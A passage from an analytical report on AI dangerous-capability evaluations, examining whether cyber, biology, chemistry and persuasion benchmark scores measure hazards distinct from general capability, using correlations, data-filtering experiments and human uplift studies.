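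If cyber skill came only from coding skill, a model built for coding should stand out in cyber too. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Meta's programming-focused Code World Model did about as well as other open models, or worse, on tests of security knowledge and capture-the-flag tasks. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the by-product view, because the comparison models may have been stronger overall. Meta had also not yet tried training the model on harmful tasks, which might have revealed more skill.

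Training data seem to matter as well. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre ran models through a simulated attack on a company network. In early 2026 the best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model from 18 months earlier. Performance still fell sharply in phases for which models had little training data, such as reverse engineering. A purely general ability would not depend so much on the subject. But models also struggled whenever they had to manage several processes at once, which is a general weakness.

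Small models provide the most direct evidence that a developer can train cyber skill separately from general capability. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers made by specialising one of Meta's Llama models for cybersecurity. It was competitive with much larger models on six security benchmarks, and the developers maintain that the specialisation did not damage its general capabilities. A general capability index can miss specialised models like this one.

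Those six benchmarks mostly test knowledge and analysis, such as classifying types of software weakness, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can break into a server. The two kinds of evidence may be compatible because they measure different abilities. Developers can easily add security knowledge to a small model, as they could virology facts, while exploit development seems to come mainly with programming skill and persistence. The close correlation in 2024 between WMDP's cyber questions and general capability concerns security knowledge, so it doesn't show how closely exploit development tracks general capability.

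If cyber capability is a by-product of general gains in coding and reasoning, the hazard is no smaller, and a developer can't keep it out of the next model by leaving security tasks out of training. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The later checkpoint also completed both of AISI's cyber ranges, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three. The ranges have no active defenders, so these results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

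A developer could largely settle whether general programming skill explains gains on cyber benchmarks by training one copy of a model further on security tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary programming, then testing both on new cyber tasks. If the copies scored about the same, general programming skill would be enough to explain the gains, and a software index would be a reasonable early warning of them. No developer appears to have published this experiment for a leading model.

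## Biology, chemistry and persuasion benchmarks

Epoch AI has no equivalent of its Cyber ECI for biology, chemistry or persuasion, so the evidence must come from individual tests. A test probably measures something distinct from general capability if models' scores on it correlate with their scores on a different kind of test of the same hazard more strongly than general capability predicts. The evidence is stronger if the score also predicts how much the model helps people in practice, or if different training can raise or lower the score without affecting general capability scores.

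### Knowledge and troubleshooting in biology

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 four-choice questions, and part of a model's score comes from the format. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. It also found that three models shown only the answer choices scored between 50% and 55%, and that all three got the same 405 questions right this way. On the other 868 questions, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, scored 64.6%, compared with 72.4% on the full set. Its score fell to 46.3% when it had to judge each answer separately and could not compare the options.

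The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is harder than WMDP to pass by guessing. It asks about laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments in areas of virology that could be misused, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random selection would succeed between 0.1% and 6% of the time, depending on the number of statements, compared with 25% on WMDP. Of the 279 questions, 172 need images. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions.

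Two older tests also cover troubleshooting. In BioLP-Bench, the model must find an error planted in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail. ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench suite, consists of multiple-choice questions about how to fix a procedure that went wrong.

A weak model can outscore experts on biology knowledge and still do very poorly at troubleshooting. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.6% on WMDP biology, while two human experts scored 60.5%. The same model found 2.3% of the errors in BioLP-Bench, where experts found 38.4%. Scoring above experts on WMDP is therefore weak evidence that a model could help someone whose experiment has failed.

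### Four hazard tests on one panel

This doesn't yet show that troubleshooting is separate from general capability, because a stronger model might be better at both. Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in 21 configurations, running three of them both with and without extended reasoning. It ran all the configurations on the biology and chemistry tests and on 11 general benchmarks, mostly of programming and mathematics. Its charts plot safety against capability, but half of its biology capability score comes from other LAB-Bench tests, so the control for general capability also measures some of the hazard.

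Averaging the published scores on the 11 general benchmarks, after rescaling each benchmark so that the weakest configuration gets 0 and the strongest gets 1, gives a general capability score. Its rank correlation is 0.72 with both the biology and the chemistry parts of WMDP, which test knowledge, and 0.85 with both BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, which are practical tests. On this panel, the practical tests follow general capability at least as closely as the knowledge tests do. With 21 configurations, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with true values from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.85 could be chance.

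Correlations between the hazard tests are more informative:

| Pair of tests | What the two share | Correlation | Partial correlation, general score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology and WMDP chemistry | authors and format | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| WMDP biology and BioLP-Bench | subject | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| WMDP biology and ProtocolQA | subject and multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA | subject and type of task | 0.82 | 0.34 |

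If these tests measured a distinct ability in hazardous biology, WMDP biology scores should agree more closely with scores on the other biology tests than with scores on a chemistry test. Instead, they agree more closely with the chemistry scores, a pattern also found in Campbell and Fiske's data on schoolchildren.

Noise in the general score can't explain the partial correlation of 0.75 between the two parts of WMDP. Assuming that the general score has a reliability of 0.90 lowers this correlation only to 0.72, while the other three partial correlations drop to 0.2 or less. The two parts of WMDP therefore share something other than biology that the general score misses. This could be their question style or the facts a model has absorbed, which depend more on its size and training text than on its reasoning. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model without extended reasoning, ranks 16th of 21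 on the general score and seventh on WMDP biology. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, beat its sister model V3 by only 1.9 points on WMDP biology but by 28.8 points on ProtocolQA.

This may also be why 0.72 is lower than the WMDP correlations above 0.8 that Ren and colleagues found in 2024. Their general score included several knowledge tests, whereas an average dominated by mathematics and programming predicts a test of facts less well. Refusals may have lowered the correlation too. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks fifth on the general score but 11th on WMDP biology and 13th on WMDP chemistry, and later Claude models are known to refuse many WMDP questions.

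### Newer models on tests of dangerous pathogens

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, extends the comparison to newer models. Reflection ran Beam, its first open-weight model, and 12 other open models three times on each of four SecureBio tests, without tools. Two of the tests serve as natural controls: the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge, and World-Class Biology, which poses advanced research problems. The others are the text-only VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons.

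Kimi K3 led both general biology tests. Its lead over Beam disappeared on the two pathogen tests:

| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 52.0% | 50.5% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 60.0% | 31% |

Beam is about as good as Kimi K3 on pathogens although it is about ten points worse at biology in general, which is the pattern a hazard-specific difference would produce. Beam's own refusals don't explain this pattern. Beam refuses high-risk biology requests more often than all but one of the other models, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer on the VCT, so Beam's VCT score is more likely to be too low than too high.

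But the tests are short, and a score near 50% on 107 questions has a standard error of almost five points. Beam trails by 10.8 points on molecular biology and leads by 1.5 on the VCT. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference between those gaps is only about one and a half times its standard error. The ranking at the top of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is even less reliable, since one point separates the first five models. With 13 models and four tests, some pair of models was also likely to show a striking reversal by chance.

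Beam came first on the pathogen questions but 11th of 13 models on each of two tasks in SecureBio's agent benchmark, which involve using software tools. One task is to design DNA fragments that can be joined together, and the other is to get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Each task uses only ten DNA sequences, and 11 of the 13 models solved every fragment-design problem at least once in three attempts, so that task barely separates the models. Still, a single "biology" rating for Beam would hide the difference between its knowledge of laboratory methods and its ability to carry out a design.

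Reflection doesn't correlate any of these scores with a general index, and no other published analysis appears to do so for the VCT on a large panel of models. The VCT measures practical knowledge better than WMDP does, but nobody has shown that it measures anything other than general capability. The obvious next step is to predict VCT scores from both a general index and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has the same format, and check whether the same models have similar residuals on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

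### Filtering biology out of the training data

To test whether hazardous knowledge can be separated from general capability, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some after removing documents on biology that could be misused. The stronger of two filters discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on WMDP biology, and the filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, so filtering removed almost half of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. On the 868 questions that models couldn't guess from the answer choices, scores fell from 43.2% to 34.7% and 33.9%. General scores changed little. With the weaker filter, accuracy on MMLU went from 45.7% to 44.7%, while scores on tests of common sense and reading stayed level or rose slightly. The filtered models also stayed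 well below the unfiltered one after further training on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, so the knowledge was missing, not just suppressed.

A single result like this is enough to show that two abilities can be separated. If WMDP biology measured only general capability, no change in training could lower its score without also lowering general capability. As with the unlearning experiment on Zephyr-7B, the correlation among ordinary models reflects how developers usually train models, and it would not hold for a developer that filtered its data. However, the models in this experiment were small and weaker than others of their size, and the filter removed facts but not the ability to use them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Troubleshooting, which depends more on reasoning,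 may be harder to remove.

### Beam's low score in chemistry

Chemistry has fewer tests than biology, and WMDP is still the most common. Reflection reports that Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, while GLM-5.3, the best open model Reflection tested, scored 78.2%. The 15.8-point gap is about five times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it. Reflection describes Beam's capabilities on this test as limited.

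Whether the gap is specific to the hazard depends on how the two models compare in general. Reflection says that Beam competes with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, which scored 77.5% on the chemistry questions. If that is right, Beam's chemistry score is about 15 points lower than its general capability suggests. The biology results fit this reading, since Beam and GLM-5.3 are level on World-Class Biology (37.9% and 37.5%), and Beam and GLM-5.2 are level on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (61.0% and 60.7%). But Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and work as an agent, and claimed parity on those tasks is weak evidence of how many facts the model has stored. Knowing fewer facts overall would lower a model's score on a chemistry quiz even if the models did not differ in weapons-related knowledge.

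The scoring method may have widened the gap. Reflection took the most probable answer letter as each model's answer, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* does, without letting the model write anything. This avoids refusals, but it also stops a reasoning model from thinking before it answers. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, where models wrote out their answers, extended reasoning raised the WMDP chemistry scores of two of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models by about seven points each. A model that relies heavily on reasoning loses more under Reflection's method than one that remembers the answer.

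Deliberate removal of chemistry from Beam's training data seems less likely. The report describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and says future models will have filters for individual harms. To find the cause, Reflection could give Beam and GLM-5.3 an ordinary chemistry test under the same rule. If Beam trailed by 15 points there too, the gap would be in chemistry or knowledge as a whole.

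A low relative score doesn't show that a model is safe either. Two human experts scored 43.3% on the same questions, according to Shanghai AI Lab, and Beam scored well above that. Reflection judged Beam's chemical risk to be limited partly because other open models already have as much knowledge. This judgement is about how much Beam adds, and it would hold even if all of those models were dangerous.

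The chemistry tests in Shanghai AI Lab's panel give one modest sign of something distinct from general capability. A test of predicting which molecules are toxic correlates at 0.40 with the general score but at 0.62 with WMDP chemistry. The partial correlation between the two tests, controlling for the general score, is 0.53, and they have different authors, unlike WMDP's biology and chemistry parts. With 21 configurations, the true partial correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The low correlation with general capability may also be due to a flaw in the toxicity test, since o4-mini, the best model on the general score, came 16th on it, behind models half as strong. Large models also do relatively well on both tests, so the shared part could again be the number of facts a model has stored.

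### From test scores to help in the laboratory

All of these tests examine the model alone, but the concern is that a model could help a person do something they otherwise couldn't. The most direct evidence on this comes from a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% in the other group. These percentages match four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

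The trial found no benefit, but it could easily have missed one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine points worse with models to six points better, which is consistent with models nearly doubling the success rate. With groups this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Very few people finished in either group, so the final count is a poor measure of partial progress. The group with models did slightly better on most of the separate tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin.

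Even so, the result weakens the case for treating benchmark scores as a measure of practical help. By mid-2025, every model in Shanghai AI Lab's panel had scored higher than the experts on WMDP biology, and o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 had also beaten them at finding errors in protocols. If those scores translated directly into help for novices, the trial should have found a large effect. The most likely reason it didn't is that a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose it, and then carry out the advice by hand. None of the benchmarks measures those steps. The trial does not show how much a model would help someone with laboratory training, and models have improved a great deal since.

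Reflection ran a much smaller study with no laboratory work. Twenty people with no science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria. Kimi K3, which has the better general biology scores, also had the higher average here, 6.6 against 0.4 for Beam, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Nine people with Beam and eight with Kimi K3 scored zero. Reflection accepts that the study can't show a difference between the models and concludes that neither gives novices material help. The study had no group without a model, so the many zero scores support that conclusion only indirectly.

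These human studies cover too few models to show whether any biology benchmark has incremental validity over a general index.

### Persuasion

Unlike with the other hazards, researchers can measure persuasion directly instead of relying on proxy tests of knowledge. They have people talk to a model and record how much their opinions change. To show that persuasiveness is distinct from general capability, they would have to find that it differs consistently between models of equal capability, or that training can change it separately.

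The best evidence is of the second kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. They compared models of different sizes and trained some specifically to persuade. This training raised the effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and instructions in the prompt raised it by up to 27%. Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than training. After persuasion training, a small open model with 8 billion parameters was about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is another sign that persuasiveness isn't just general capability.

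The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues lowered a hazard score and left general capability almost unchanged. Hackenburg and colleagues raised a hazard by means that do little for general capability. Their result matters more for safety because a general index would give little warning of a small model that someone had trained to persuade, and such training needs far less computing power than building a larger model.

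The evidence on ordinary commercial models is thinner. Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the models it evaluated in its early-warning zone for persuasion and manipulation, and found that newer releases scored worse on safety in that area. Rising general capability would produce this trend, but so would a change in how developers train their chat models. Scale is closely related to a general capability index but isn't the same thing. A fairer test would measure how much models with similar index values change people's opinions in two separate settings, to see whether the same models are more persuasive in both.

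*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results show that the hazard is substantial in absolute terms. Because the study compares models with people, it can't show whether general capability explains the models' skill.

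On present evidence, persuasion is probably less tied to general capability than biology or chemistry knowledge is. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because no one has published an equally large experiment on raising a model's biology skills through targeted training. Small models specialised in cybersecurity suggest that such training can work for knowledge too. Persuasion has no agreed benchmark that developers run on every model, so evaluators can't yet calculate a residual score for it. A general capability index is an especially poor substitute for testing persuasion.
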